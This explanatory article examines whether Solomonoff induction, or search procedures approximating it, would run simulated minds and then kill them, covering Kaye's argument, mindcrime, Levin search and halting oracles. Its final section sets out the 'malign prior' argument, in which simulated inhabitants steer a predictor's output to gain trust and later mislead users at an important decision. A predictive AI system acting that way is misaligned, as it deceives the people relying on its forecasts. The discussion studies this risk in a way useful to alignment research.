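# Whether Solomonoff induction would run candidate programs long enough for them to think

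## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Solomonoff induction is a theoretical method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. It treats every computer program that could have produced the observed data as a hypothesis about their origin, and predicts what comes next by a weighted vote among those programs, with shorter programs counting for more. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964, and the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin gave it a rigorous form a few years later. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, hold that it arguably solves the problem of finding an optimal way to reason from observed cases to unobserved ones. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes the same construction but is far more doubtful about what it achieves.

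The candidate programs in Solomonoff induction include very long and elaborate ones. In September 2020, Max Kaye argued that some of them would be minds, that the method would run these minds long enough for them to begin thinking, and that it would then have to kill them to continue looking for a better program. His argument depends on the details of the method, so those come first.

### How the method predicts

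The data arrive as a string of bits, zeros and ones, and the task is to give a probability for each possible next bit. Other problems fit this form too. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that questions about tomorrow's weather or the colour of the next raven are already questions about how a record continues, and they argue that one can restate classification problems in the same way.

A program is a string of bits. A universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program, reads the string and writes output one bit at a time, and it cannot erase what it has written. Each candidate program p is a hypothesis about the data and starts with a weight of 2^-l(p), where l(p) is the program's length in bits. Each additional bit therefore halves the weight. The weight equals the chance of producing exactly p by tossing a fair coin for each bit of the machine's input.

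For a string of observed bits x, the method adds up the weights of the programs that fit:

M(x) = the sum of 2^-l(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

(The sum counts each program once, leaving out copies that only add bits at the end which the machine never reads.) The probability that the next bit is a 1 is then M(x1) divided by M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. The probabilities for 0 and 1 can add up to slightly less than one, because some programs print x and never print another bit. Rescaling can make them add up to one.

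Suppose that only three programs existed, with invented lengths:

| Program | Output | Length | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 00000000… | 8 bits | 16/4096 |
| B | 01010101… | 10 bits | 4/4096 |
| C | 01011111… | 12 bits | 1/4096 |

The first observed bit is a 0, which fits all three programs. For the second bit, A predicts 0, while B and C predict 1, so the method gives 0 a probability of 16/21, about 76 per cent. The second bit is a 1, which makes A a refuted program, and its weight is permanently removed from the sum. After two more bits, the data are 0101. B and C both fit, so M(0101) is 5/4096. Only B continues with a 0, so M(01010) is 4/4096, and the probability of a 0 is 4/5. If the next bit is a 1 instead, B is refuted and only C remains. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, an essay by Mark Xu, introduces the method with the same string and the same comparison between 01010 and 01011.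 The real sum has infinitely many terms and no computer can calculate it exactly, but it follows the same principle as the table.

A program's length lowers its weight, but never to zero. Rathmanner and Hutter trace this combination to two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that agrees with the observations, and William of Ockham advised keeping only the simplest. Solomonoff induction keeps them all and gives the simpler ones more weight. The formula does not include running time, the number of elementary steps that a program has executed, so a program that would compute for a trillion years before printing its next bit has the same weight as a program of the same length that prints at once.

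Human beings came into the discussion because of another property of Solomonoff induction, a limit on how much worse it can predict than any program in its mixture. Suppose each prediction is scored by a loss of one bit if the method gave probability 1/2 to what happened next, two bits for probability 1/4, and so on, with no loss for a certainty that proved correct. If a program p fits the data, its weight is one of the terms in M(x), so M(x) is at least 2^-l(p) and the total loss never exceeds l(p) bits, however long the record grows. Sterkenburg proves the general version, which also covers predictors that give probabilities. The total loss of a weighted mixture never exceeds that of any member by more than the negative logarithm of that member's starting weight, which is the member's length when the weights are 2^-l. If some program a billion bits long could predict as well as a capable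 person, the total loss of Solomonoff induction would exceed that person's by at most a billion bits over any stretch of data.

### Kaye's argument

An argument of this type was circulating on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, in the weeks before Kaye wrote. Elliot Temple, who posts as "curi", had asked whether an idea that is short in English is also short as a program. He argued that if it is not, most people's reasons for trusting simple explanations don't support Solomonoff induction, because those reasons come from experience with English. Several commenters replied that the two lengths can differ by no more than a fixed amount, because a program could simulate an English speaker, give the speaker the English sentence, and have the speaker make the prediction. The simulation may be enormous, but its size is the same for every sentence. One commenter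 admitted that the bound was very loose. The commenters used the simulated speaker to compare two lengths, which did not require running the simulation.

Kaye asked what would happen if someone did. On 9 September 2020, Kaye (2020), in *SI murders people. a lot*, told the Fallible Ideas list, an email group for philosophical discussion in which Temple took part, that a nearly infinite number of people would die before Solomonoff induction ("SI" in his title) found a good answer. With the steps that he takes for granted written out, the reasoning is this:

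1. A mind can take the form of an ordinary computer program.
2. Solomonoff induction searches through all programs, so its search includes those that are minds.
3. It does not throw programs out too early, "esp when they're long".
4. A program that computes a mind therefore runs for long enough to start thinking.
5. The search has to stop that program in order to go on to a better one.
6. Stopping a mind is killing it, and killing a mind is murder, whether or not the mind is human.

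Kaye defends very little of this. He assumes that readers of LessWrong already accept the first and last premises, and remarks that he would be much more worried about their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with a person's range of thought) if they did not. He gives no reason for the third premise, although the fourth depends on it. The phrase about long programs is especially puzzling, since the formula relates a program's length to its weight and does not specify how many steps a long program runs.

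Kaye spends more effort on how many victims there would be. He argues that minds grow longer as they learn, because knowledge takes up space in the program. A newborn's brain may contain more neurons than an adult's, but it is more generic and so needs fewer bits to specify. Shorter minds are also more common in the search. If he is right, a search that goes through programs roughly in order of length would reach infants well before anyone able to predict anything, so the trouble would begin before the search reached the capable forecaster the LessWrong commenters had in mind. Kaye does not discuss whether a program that computes an infant would also print the observed data and so remain a candidate.

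He expected the reply that the search would find a shorter, mindless program first, and that the simulated person only sets an upper limit on the program's length. He answers that without a theory of AGI, nobody knows how short a program can be and still be a mind. For some problems, the shortest adequate program might even consist of a mind together with some English text. He also worries that if research on the method attracts serious money before there is such a theory, people might create and kill minds before they realise it. Evolutionary algorithms, which vary and select programs over many rounds, could make this easier. He considers it practically certain to happen in a search for an AGI.

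Some of these points are about the ideal method, with its infinite supply of programs, and others are about machines that people might one day build modelled on it. Kaye did not expect a disaster from such machines, and wrote that the matter was "not serious in that sense". He thought he had found a moral upper limit on the programs that the method may consider, and from this he derived a ban on searching beyond the limit and a dilemma about how human researchers learn.

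The post was a draft. Kaye asked for feedback and said he was thinking of posting it to LessWrong after changing some passages to sound less like an outsider. The only respondent, Temple, did not address the moral argument. He thought people on LessWrong do not generally regard Solomonoff induction as something to actually carry out. He also complained, among other things, that they had never explained when one surviving hypothesis overtakes another.

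Kaye answered later the same day by asking how one eliminates a program that gives a probability for the next bit instead of a definite 0 or 1. Somebody would have to judge when to drop it, he said, and some patterns hold for a very long time before they fail. He linked to a video about such patterns in numbers, with a 52-digit number in its title. That number is a well-known counterexample, the smallest positive whole number n for which n^17 + 9 and (n+1)^17 + 9 have a common factor greater than 1. If a program checked each n in turn and always predicted "no common factor", nobody could wait long enough to see it proved wrong.

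So on the day he asserted premise 3, Kaye was also asking how elimination works. Sterkenburg explains part of it. After each bit, the method multiplies every predictor's weight by the probability that predictor gave to the bit, then rescales all the weights. A poor predictor loses weight, but it is eliminated only if it gave the actual bit a probability of zero. This supports Kaye in one respect, since the method is slow to eliminate predictors. But it also makes premise 5 harder to defend, because a program whose weight is shrinking need not stop running.

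Kaye put the text on his own website under the same date. That version, *SI murders people. a lot* (2020), ends with an extra line that offers the argument as a "moral proof". He does not seem to have posted it to LessWrong at the time. GreaterWrong (2020), an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists nothing by him or with that title among the forum's posts for 7 to 13 September 2020, though he may have posted it later. Nobody who works on Solomonoff induction is on record as having answered him, but that isn't evidence for or against the argument.

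### Earlier forms of the worry

Kaye believed that nobody had yet said "out loud" that the method raises the problem of murder, but Eliezer Yudkowsky had published the central idea nearly twelve years earlier. His *Nonperson Predicates* (2008) describes an artificial intelligence that tries to predict the people around it. Astronomers came to predict the planets by simulating simplified planets moment by moment, and the most accurate model of a person may likewise be a simulation detailed enough to be a person. Humans think slowly, yet may already consider and discard many hypotheses before finding the truth. A machine might go through trillions, and Yudkowsky asked what follows if these are people "who die when they are disproven". He wanted a test that could certify a model as definitely not a person before the machine ran it.

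In Yudkowsky's scenario, minds appear because the data are about people. A good model of a person has to reproduce whatever makes people behave as they do, so building such models and running them in detail helps the machine predict the data. In Kaye's argument, minds appear whatever the data are about, because the search covers all programs. His argument therefore applies more widely, but it lacks Yudkowsky's reason for expecting any particular mind to last beyond its first few wrong bits.

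Jacob Cannell introduced Solomonoff induction itself to the discussion in his 2010 LessWrong post *Dreams of AIXI*. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an ideal agent that uses Solomonoff induction to predict the results of its actions. Cannell argued that running such an algorithm on an infinite machine would, as a side effect, create all the universes its programs describe, including their conscious inhabitants. He was interested in whether humans might be living in such a simulation, and said little about what happens to the inhabitants when a program fails. His post makes clearer than Kaye's that a program can compute either a single mind that does the predicting or a whole world in which minds live, and that in the second case one wrong bit of output would mean the end of everyone in it.

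Alex Altair's 2012 LessWrong post *Computation Hazards* placed the problem in a wider class of harms that could arise merely from doing a vast amount of computing. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the name that lasted, "mindcrime", for moral harm done inside a computation, such as harm to conscious beings it contains. The term covers suffering as well as death, whereas Kaye's charge concerns only death and would apply even if every mind in the search were content.

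LessWrong's reference entry on mindcrime mentions Solomonoff induction as an unrealistic example, which predicts by running many simulations of the environment and seeing which of them match reality. According to the entry, an advanced system would probably do something more efficient, such as handling a probability distribution over a person's possible states instead of simulating exact people one after another. The entry also warns that this more efficient model might still contain enough of a person to be conscious. It thus accepts the connection that Kaye drew, and treats practical systems as a greater concern than the ideal one.

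Kaye's own contribution is therefore the middle of the argument, premises 3 to 5, where he claims that the method, in its normal operation, gives minds time to think and then cuts them off. Those premises assume that Solomonoff induction runs programs, but the formula above only defines a sum over them. If something does run them, we still need to know when a program stops, how much computing it takes to produce a mind, and whether an observer could tell that the program had begun to think. The moral premise depends on whether running the program would create a conscious being and whether discarding the program would kill that being. The "has to" in premise 5 is wrong if the search can pause its programs, or skip the ones that might be minds, and still be practical to run.

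## Does Solomonoff induction actually run programs?

The formula for M(x) defines a number, the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x, and contains no instruction to run them. The sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … equals 1 whether or not anyone adds up the terms. Similarly, a program's output either begins with 0101 or does not, even if no computer ever runs the program. If Solomonoff induction is only this definition, Kaye's second premise is false, because a definition does not search through programs or run the ones that are minds.

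There is no procedure for computing M(x) to whatever accuracy one chooses, as there is for most sums in a mathematics textbook. Anyone who wants an actual prediction therefore has to settle for something that only approaches M(x).

### Why no algorithm computes the sum

Suppose x is 0101 and we want to list the programs that contribute to M(0101). We could run each program and list it if it prints 0101, but not if it prints 0100. Some programs, though, will be silent, meaning that they are still computing and have not yet printed the next bit. A silent program might print it on the next step, in a trillion years, or never.

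Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. This is the halting problem, and determining whether a silent program will print again is the same problem in another form. For any program q, we can write a second program that runs q without printing anything, then prints a 1 if q stops. An algorithm that could always tell whether the second program will print could also always tell whether q stops.

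This makes some individual terms of the sum undecidable. An argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963, against Rudolf Carnap's system of inductive logic, also rules out calculating the total without settling every term. It shows that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, where learning a sequence means that the predictor's probability for the correct next bit approaches 1. Sterkenburg gives the proof in a few lines. If a predictor is computable, a computer can calculate its probabilities at each point and choose a bit to which it gives a probability of 1/2 or less. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, so it never learns the sequence.

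For example, a simple predictor might estimate the probability of each bit from how often it has appeared, after adding one imaginary 0 and one imaginary 1 to the count. At the start, 0 and 1 are equally likely, so let the first bit be 0. The predictor now gives 0 a probability of 2/3, so the next bit is 1, the less likely bit. That produces another tie, and the next bit is 0 again. The result is 010101…, a simple pattern that this predictor will never learn.

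Solomonoff induction learns every computable sequence. As the previous section explained, its total loss on a sequence never exceeds the length of a program that prints it. If M were computable, a computer could generate a sequence on which M loses at least one bit at every step. The total loss would eventually exceed the length of any program that prints the sequence, which contradicts the bound, so M is not computable.

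### Approaching the sum from below

No algorithm can compute M(x) exactly, but one can approximate it from below. It starts with an estimate of zero, runs more and more programs for longer and longer, and adds a program's weight when that program prints x. The estimate never falls and eventually gets as close to M(x) as one likes, but there is no general way to know how close it is at any given time. Quantities that an algorithm can approximate in this way are called "semi-computable".

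The invented programs from the previous section illustrate this. After the data 0101, programs B and C have both printed the right bits, and the estimate of M(0101) is 5/4096. Suppose there is also a program D that is only 6 bits long, has printed 010, and has printed nothing since. If D eventually prints a 1, the estimate rises by 64/4096 to 69/4096. If it never prints again, 5/4096 was already the final value.

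The predictions are harder to approximate than M itself, because each prediction is one value of M divided by another, and the estimates of both can rise. Before D prints anything more, the estimated probability that a 0 follows 0101 is 4/5. If D then prints 01011, the estimate drops to 4/69, less than 6 per cent, and another slow program could raise it again. Sterkenburg proves that the predictions are not even semi-computable, a result he credits to Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter. The estimates eventually converge, but a later one may be worse than an earlier one.

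A forecaster cannot wait forever, so at some point it has to use its current estimate. Sterkenburg points out that no computer can follow an uncomputable rule for when to stop waiting, while a computable rule yields an ordinary computable predictor, which by Putnam's argument will never learn some computable sequences. Kaye's third premise is that the method does not throw programs out too early. But "early" has no meaning in the ideal sum, which involves no time, and in a working approximation the designer decides how long to wait.

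### Procedures that do run programs

The procedure for approximating M(x) does run programs. It cannot finish one before starting the next, because a program that never halts would block all those after it. The usual solution is dovetailing, which gives each program some steps in turn. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) compares this to Georg Cantor's method of listing all pairs of whole numbers by zigzagging across an infinite grid. If each row is a program and each column is a step number, the zigzag reaches each step of each program after a finite time.

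Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a dovetailer that Ming Li and Paul Vitányi call SIMPLE. It runs programs one step at a time, in an order that begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. The first program gets every second step, the second every fourth, the third every eighth, and so on. The hundredth program gets its first turn at step 2^99, roughly 6 followed by 29 zeros, and gets more turns after that. On each turn, a program continues from where it stopped.

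*A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* imagines a "Great Programmer" who uses this schedule to compute all computable universes at once. The creatures in them live by local time and don't know how many steps the computer spends on other universes between two of their moments. Such a dovetailer is easy to write, and an ordinary computer can start running it, but *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) notes that in practice a computer could run only a short initial portion.

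In SIMPLE, a program's share of the steps depends on its place in the list. In Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, the share depends on the program's length. A program of length l receives about 2^-l of all steps, which matches its starting weight in Solomonoff induction. Levin designed the search for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number, and it stops when some program produces a correct answer. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (Özkural 2013) describes an adaptation of Levin search as the optimal way to approximate Solomonoff induction. It adds that the search may continue after the first success, because a more probable program may need more time.

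A physical computer cannot run infinitely many programs at once, so Schaul and Schmidhuber, in *Towards Practical Universal Search*, divide the search into phases. In phase k, the computer runs every program of length l ≤ k for at most 2^(k-l) steps. Phase k+1 adds programs of length k+1 and doubles the step limit for the shorter ones. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) gives the same rule and counts the steps needed to check a program's answer toward its limit.

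Suppose that a machine has only four programs, 0, 10, 110 and 111. No program is the beginning of another, so the machine always knows where a program ends. Phase 1 runs program 0 for one step. Phase 2 runs program 0 for two steps and program 10 for one. All four programs take part in phase 3, and if none of them stops by itself, it goes like this:

| Program | Length | Limit in phase 3 | Steps executed if it restarts | Steps executed if it resumes |
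|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 to 4 | 3 and 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 110 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 8 | 8 steps | 5 steps |

In any given phase of Levin search, each additional bit of length halves the time a program gets, so the longest programs get the least time. Kaye, however, thought the method was especially slow to throw out long programs.

The two right-hand columns of the table describe different machines. The usual phased version restarts every program from its first step in each phase. By the end of phase 3, it has executed 12 steps in total, including the first step of program 0 three times. A machine that saved each program's state and resumed from there would get equally far in 8 steps.

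Restarting adds less running time than one might expect. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so, as Schmidhuber points out in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, roughly half of all the time goes to the latest phase. Restarting also means the machine does not have to store the state of every unfinished program, and the number of those grows very quickly.

Restarting a thinking program is very different from resuming it. Suppose a 100-bit program begins to think at its millionth step. The phased search first runs it in phase 100, for one step, and doubles the limit each phase, reaching 2^20 (1,048,576) steps in phase 120. The first 20 runs stop before any thinking begins. In phase 120, the program thinks for about 49,000 steps before the run ends. Phase 121 starts again from the beginning, repeats the same thoughts, and continues for about another million steps. A resuming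 search would go through each thought once, with long pauses. The repeated runs are an ordinary part of the phased search, and whether they matter morally depends on what consciousness is.

In this example, the machine stops the program because its time for that phase has run out, regardless of the program's output. Kaye had a different reason in mind, which was that the search needs to move on to a better program.

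In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber (2000) connects these phases to the Solomonoff sum. He removes the goal from Levin search, so that it keeps computing everything, and calls the result FAST. The total weight of the programs that print x in a given phase approaches M(x) as the phases go on. But no computable rule can pick out, for every x, a phase in which the total equals M(x), because such a rule would make M computable. Later phases also take a great deal of computation. *The program is still there* (2026) cites the standard estimate that, for a program of length l that runs for t steps, Levin search finds it in at most 2^l times t steps, up to a constant factor.

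### A machine with the answers to halting questions

The procedures described so far run programs because they have no other general way to find out what the programs print. Theorists also study an imaginary device, the halting oracle, that correctly answers whether any given program will ever stop. The device is defined as giving these answers, with no account of how it finds them. A machine with such an oracle could use Solomonoff induction without running any of the candidate programs.

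To find out whether p's output begins with 0101, the machine writes a new program that would simulate p and stop only if p printed 0101. It then queries the oracle about whether the new program would stop, and so gets its answer without running either program.

The machine can find the whole sum in the same way. It writes a program that would dovetail through all programs, add up the weights of those that print 0101, and stop if the total exceeded 1/2. It then asks the oracle whether this program would stop. If the answer is no, M(0101) is at most 1/2, and the machine asks the same question about 1/4. If the answer is yes, it asks about 3/4. Each answer halves the range of possible values, so 20 questions locate M(0101) to within a millionth. These dovetailing programs would run every mind that any program computes, but they exist only as text that the machine gives to the oracle.

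Even this machine would not be a universal predictor in every sense. Sterkenburg observes that Putnam's argument also applies to it, because someone with the same oracle could construct a sequence that the machine never learns.

The definition of an oracle does not require it to run programs to produce its answers, though a defender of Kaye might suspect that it must do so secretly. That would be true of a computer so fast that it completes infinitely many steps in a moment, since it determines whether a program stops by running it. Cannell's argument that Solomonoff induction would create whole universes was about an infinite machine that runs the algorithm. The infinitely fast computer and the oracle machine would make exactly the same predictions, although the computer runs every candidate program and the oracle machine runs none. We therefore cannot tell from Solomonoff induction's predictions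 whether any minds ran to produce them.

On LessWrong, the commenter amit corrected Altair's *Computation Hazards* by pointing out that Solomonoff induction is an uncomputable formalism and therefore not a computation. The correction is right, and it also applies to Kaye. The claim that "Solomonoff induction would run minds" can only be true of procedures that approximate Solomonoff induction.

Even then, the answer depends on which procedure one means. The usual way to make a practical approximation is to limit quantities such as the number of steps. Sterkenburg shows that, with a suitable choice of universal machine and limits, any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. One can choose the machine so that it runs only that predictor within the limits, so an approximation in this sense might run just one program, and one that doesn't think.

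Kaye's argument is much stronger for a dovetailer or a Levin search that runs forever over all programs. Such a procedure eventually gives every program any finite number of steps. If a program computes a mind that begins to think at a certain step, the procedure will reach that step unless a rule removes the program first.

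## When is a program discarded, and how long has it run by then?

A search based on Solomonoff induction permanently discards any program that prints a bit that disagrees with the data, because the program cannot take back a printed bit. A program that has printed only correct bits remains a candidate.

This rule sets no limit on running time. A silent program, such as program D in the previous section, has printed no wrong bits, so the search keeps it even if a billion years pass without another bit. Some silent programs will never print again, which *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* compares to the possibility of a universe ending at any moment. No algorithm can identify all of these programs, so the search has to keep running them.

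Kaye's third premise, that the method does not discard programs too early, is therefore true of silent programs. It holds more strongly than he needed, since the method never discards a program for staying silent, however long the silence lasts. But if a program prints a wrong bit on its tenth step, the search discards it at that step, whatever it would have computed later.

### Long programs

The rule doesn't depend on length either, although Kaye thought long programs get extra time. If two programs compute the same mind and one is 20 bits longer, the longer one has about a millionth of the shorter one's weight and, in Levin search, gets about a millionth as many steps.

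Kaye is right if we measure time by the computer's clock. Suppose both programs print a wrong bit on their trillionth step. The search has to do about a million times as much work to reach that step in the longer program, so the longer program stays on the list far longer. But it spends the extra time waiting for its turn. When the search drops them, both programs have executed exactly a trillion steps and done the same amount of thinking. Kaye also held that minds grow longer as they learn, so the most knowledgeable minds would wait the longest.

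A long program could also last because it contains a copy of the data. A program that consists of the instruction "print the following" and a string of 1,000 bits will survive 1,000 observations if the string matches them. But there are 2^1000 such programs, one for each possible string, and only one has the right string. Half of them fail at the first bit, half of the remainder at the second, and so on. Long programs of this type are no more likely than short ones to get the next bit right.

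### Five programs and the data 0101

The following five programs are invented, and they cover the main possibilities. The data are 0101.

| Program | What it does | When the search drops it | Thinking done by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | Prints a 1 on step 10; would start computing a mind on step 1,000,000 | Step 10 | None |
| Slow | Computes a mind from the start; prints its first bit, a 1, on step 10^18 | Step 10^18 | Nearly 10^18 steps |
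| Plain | Prints 010101… and contains no mind | Never, if the data keep alternating | None |
| World | Simulates a world with people and prints 0101 from events in it | Not on these data, but perhaps later | All the thinking in that world so far |
| Silent | Computes a mind for ever and prints nothing | Never | No limit |

Hasty's first output bit is a 1, but the data starts with a 0, so the search drops Hasty 999,990 steps before it would have begun to think. The search can drop it this early only because it compares output with data as it goes. A dovetailer such as SIMPLE, which runs all programs without checking their output, would keep running Hasty past the millionth step.

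Kaye's argument needs a program like Slow, whose first bit is also wrong but comes only after 10^18 steps of thought. A computer running only Slow at a billion steps a second would take about 32 years to reach that bit. In the phased version of Levin search, Slow's time limit starts at one step and doubles with each phase, so it takes 60 doublings to exceed 10^18. The search therefore cuts off Slow's first 60 runs because they reach the time limit, and ends the 61st because the bit is wrong.

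Solomonoff induction keeps every program that fits the data, so finding Plain, which fits, does not remove the others. This contradicts Kaye's fifth premise, that the search has to stop a mind to move on to a better program. If Plain is 10 bits long and World is 1,000 bits long, Plain has 2^990 times as much weight, and World makes almost no difference to the forecast. That ratio stays the same as long as both fit. Solomonoff induction has no stopping point, whereas a Levin search that stops at the first correct answer would stop World once it had found Plain.

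World is based on an example in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The program simulates a universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon, and a 0 if there is not. Suppose its first four readings are 0101. To forecast the fifth bit, the search needs to run World only until the next reading. It can then pause the simulation until the fifth observation arrives. If World has printed a 1 and the observation is a 0, the observation refutes World. The people in the simulation need not have made any mistake, because the error may be only that events in their world did not match somebody else's data.

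Silent never contributes to M(0101), but the search can't discard it because it never contradicts the data. A search that resumes programs would let the mind in Silent think forever, with long pauses between turns.

In the email thread, Kaye also remarked that if the method is a simple algorithm, it will run many versions of itself among its candidates. He did not mention that the candidates will then include a dovetailer that prints nothing, since this is a short program, and that no observation can ever refute it. This inner dovetailer runs all programs without checking their output, so it takes Hasty past its tenth step, eventually reaches the mind at step 1,000,000, and continues Slow beyond the wrong bit. When the outer search breaks off a computation, the same computation is therefore still running, far more slowly, inside a program that the search never drops. Anyone who claims that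 the search ends a mind has to explain why this other copy doesn't count.

### How soon a wrong bit comes

Most programs have nothing to do with the data. As a rough model, suppose that each bit such a program prints is right with probability 1/2, like a coin flip. The chance that at least the first bit is right is 1/2, the chance that at least the first two are right is 1/4, and so on. The average number of correct bits before the first error is the sum of these chances:

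1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

A program prints two bits on average, including the wrong one, before the search discards it. About one program in a thousand gets its first ten bits right, and about one in a million gets its first twenty.

How long a program unrelated to the data runs therefore depends on how many steps it takes to print each bit. It lasts 2,000 steps on average if it prints a bit every 1,000 steps, and 2 × 10^18 if it prints one every 10^18. Such a program will have time to think only if it prints very slowly or starts printing late.

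This matters greatly for simulated worlds. Xu discusses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule and can form very complicated patterns. One of the simplest ways to get output from it is to read the same cell at every tick, starting with the first. Xu considers the objection that any intelligent life would appear too late to control the early part of this output. The same delay is a problem for Kaye, because if life takes a billion ticks to appear, the program has to print a billion correct bits first. On the coin-flip model, the chance of that is 1 in 2^1,000,000,000. The search would drop almost every such world within a few ticks, before anything in it was alive.

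The program with the iron on the Moon is different because it prints nothing until 2100. The search would run all of human history up to that year before any observation could refute the program. On the coin-flip model, the people in the program would then have an average of two hourly readings left.

Xu points out that some huge numbers have very short descriptions, so an instruction to begin reading at a huge number need not take many more bits than an instruction to begin at zero. If the instruction to wait takes 20 bits, it divides the program's weight by about a million, whether the wait is a thousand ticks or 10^100. So Kaye's fourth premise, that a program which computes a mind runs long enough to start thinking, is true of worlds that wait before printing but false of worlds that print constantly from the beginning. How the total weight divides between the two kinds depends on the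 choice of universal machine.

### Predictors that give probabilities

All the programs so far print definite bits. If a program instead gives a probability for the next bit, the method multiplies the program's weight by the probability it gave to the observed bit. Nobody has to judge when to drop the program, contrary to what Kaye thought.

A program that prints definite bits is the extreme case. It gives probability 1 to the bit it prints and 0 to the other, so a single error multiplies its weight by zero. Sterkenburg quotes the philosopher Kevin Kelly as saying that a predictor would "go into a coma" after an outcome it had considered impossible, but the mixture continues without that program.

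The weight of a less confident predictor never reaches zero. Suppose that Even always gives 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each, while Tilted always gives 0 a probability of 3/4. They start with equal weights. On the data 0101, Even's weight is multiplied by 1/2 four times, for a total factor of 1/16. Tilted's is multiplied by 3/4, 1/4, 3/4 and 1/4, for a total factor of 9/256. The ratio is 16 to 9 in favour of Even. If the data go on alternating, the ratio is about 315 to 1 after 40 bits. But Tilted is still in the mixture, and it would be ahead again if the next 15 bits were all zeros.

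The same arithmetic shows when one surviving hypothesis overtakes another, which Temple complained nobody had explained. A predictor whose program is d bits longer than a rival's starts with 2^-d of the rival's weight. It overtakes the rival when its total loss, measured in bits as before, is lower by more than d bits. If Even's program were 20 bits longer than Tilted's, Even would overtake Tilted at the 98th bit of the alternating data. If two programs print definite bits and have both been right every time, neither overtakes the other.

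A real search might still drop predictors whose weight had become very small. If the designer chose a cutoff of one billionth, and Even and Tilted were the only predictors and started with equal weight, the search would drop Tilted at the 146th bit. The designer's choice of cutoff is the judgement Kaye was asking about. The limit on how much worse the method can do than any of its members no longer covers a dropped predictor.

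A hypothesis that gives probabilities can also be run as a set of programs, each with its random bits already written into it. *A Technical Introduction* proves that feeding random bits to a universal machine produces the same predictions as a weighted mixture of such hypotheses. For example, a program that tosses two fair coins for each bit of output, and prints a 1 if both land heads and a 0 otherwise, behaves as Tilted predicts. If the results of the tosses are written into the program in advance, there are four equally weighted versions for the first bit, and three of them print a 0. If the observed bit is a 1, those three become refuted programs, and a quarter of the weight remains. Tilted's weight also falls to a quarter of what it was.

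Both approaches give the same forecasts, but they treat a simulated world with chance events differently. If one program calculates the probabilities, a surprising bit lowers its weight but the program keeps running. If there is a separate program for each possible course of events, the surprising bit refutes most of them, and any people they were simulating are discarded with them. Kaye treated programs that give probabilities as a difficulty for the method, but they are also a difficulty for his own argument, because a search that uses them never has to stop one for a bad prediction.

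### When the inhabitants choose the output

In all these cases, the search only compares a program's output bits with the observed bits, so a program that contains a mind fares no better or worse than a mindless program with the same output. There may be one exception. In a 2016 blog post, the researcher Paul Christiano argued that the people in a simulated world might deliberately control what their program prints. Xu's essay, which sets out the argument in detail, calls the Solomonoff prior (the starting weights of all the programs) "malign" in its title because these people might use their control for their own purposes.

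Running time does not affect a program's weight, so a short program can simulate an entire universe, and some universes will produce intelligent life. Xu estimates that a version of the Game of Life with a suitable starting pattern and a way of reading its output might take about 16 bytes, and gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. The data behind an important real decision might contain a megabyte of information, so specifying the world would take up only a tiny part of the length of any program that fits the data.

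The inhabitants might then discover that their physics is simple, and infer that their world is among the programs that someone elsewhere could use for prediction. They could work out which events in their world are most likely to determine the output, and control those events to make the program print what the users were going to observe. Once the program had gained a large share of the weight, they could change the output when the users were relying on it for an important decision.

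The inhabitants might even predict better than an honest model of the data. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* explains that they can consider that someone is feeding the data into a Solomonoff predictor with a particular prior, which the method cannot do by itself. They can then ignore worlds where nobody uses the method and concentrate on predicting the few where their output matters. According to Xu, the program doesn't need an instruction to switch away from correct predictions, because it contains only a world and the people who live there come up with the plan. This is Xu's answer to the objection that a program which predicts correctly and then switches must be longer than one which only predicts correctly.

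If this works, it changes Kaye's picture considerably. Capable inhabitants would keep their programs in the search, and those programs would be among the last to be dropped. A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign* pointed out that every observed departure from the truth counts against such a program, so its inhabitants would probably wait until late to depart from it. That would give them plenty of time to think. They would also have chosen the wrong bit that got their program dropped, which makes it harder to say that the search murdered them.

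The main objection is that the inhabitants could not know enough to carry out the plan. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist made this case in 2024, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. The inhabitants live inside a computer program, so they cannot compute the Solomonoff prior, which is uncomputable, or exactly simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but practical approximations favour fast programs, and a program that has to compute a whole universe first is extremely slow. Nostalgebraist concludes that the inhabitants can influence only the true prior, which they cannot reason about well enough.

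The inhabitants also face a timing problem. If they simulate a user whose search includes their own world, their simulation contains a copy of themselves and has to compute a great deal else, so the copy always lags behind them. By the time they see the user read a bit from their world, it is too late for them to change the event that produced it.

One commenter replied that people often influence a process without being able to reproduce it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals of competence the government looks for without building a copy of it and the other nine experts. Nostalgebraist answered that one has to check whether an idealisation leaves out something that matters. The layer of disturbed air around an aeroplane wing is very thin, but leaving it out of a calculation gives badly wrong values for the forces on the wing.

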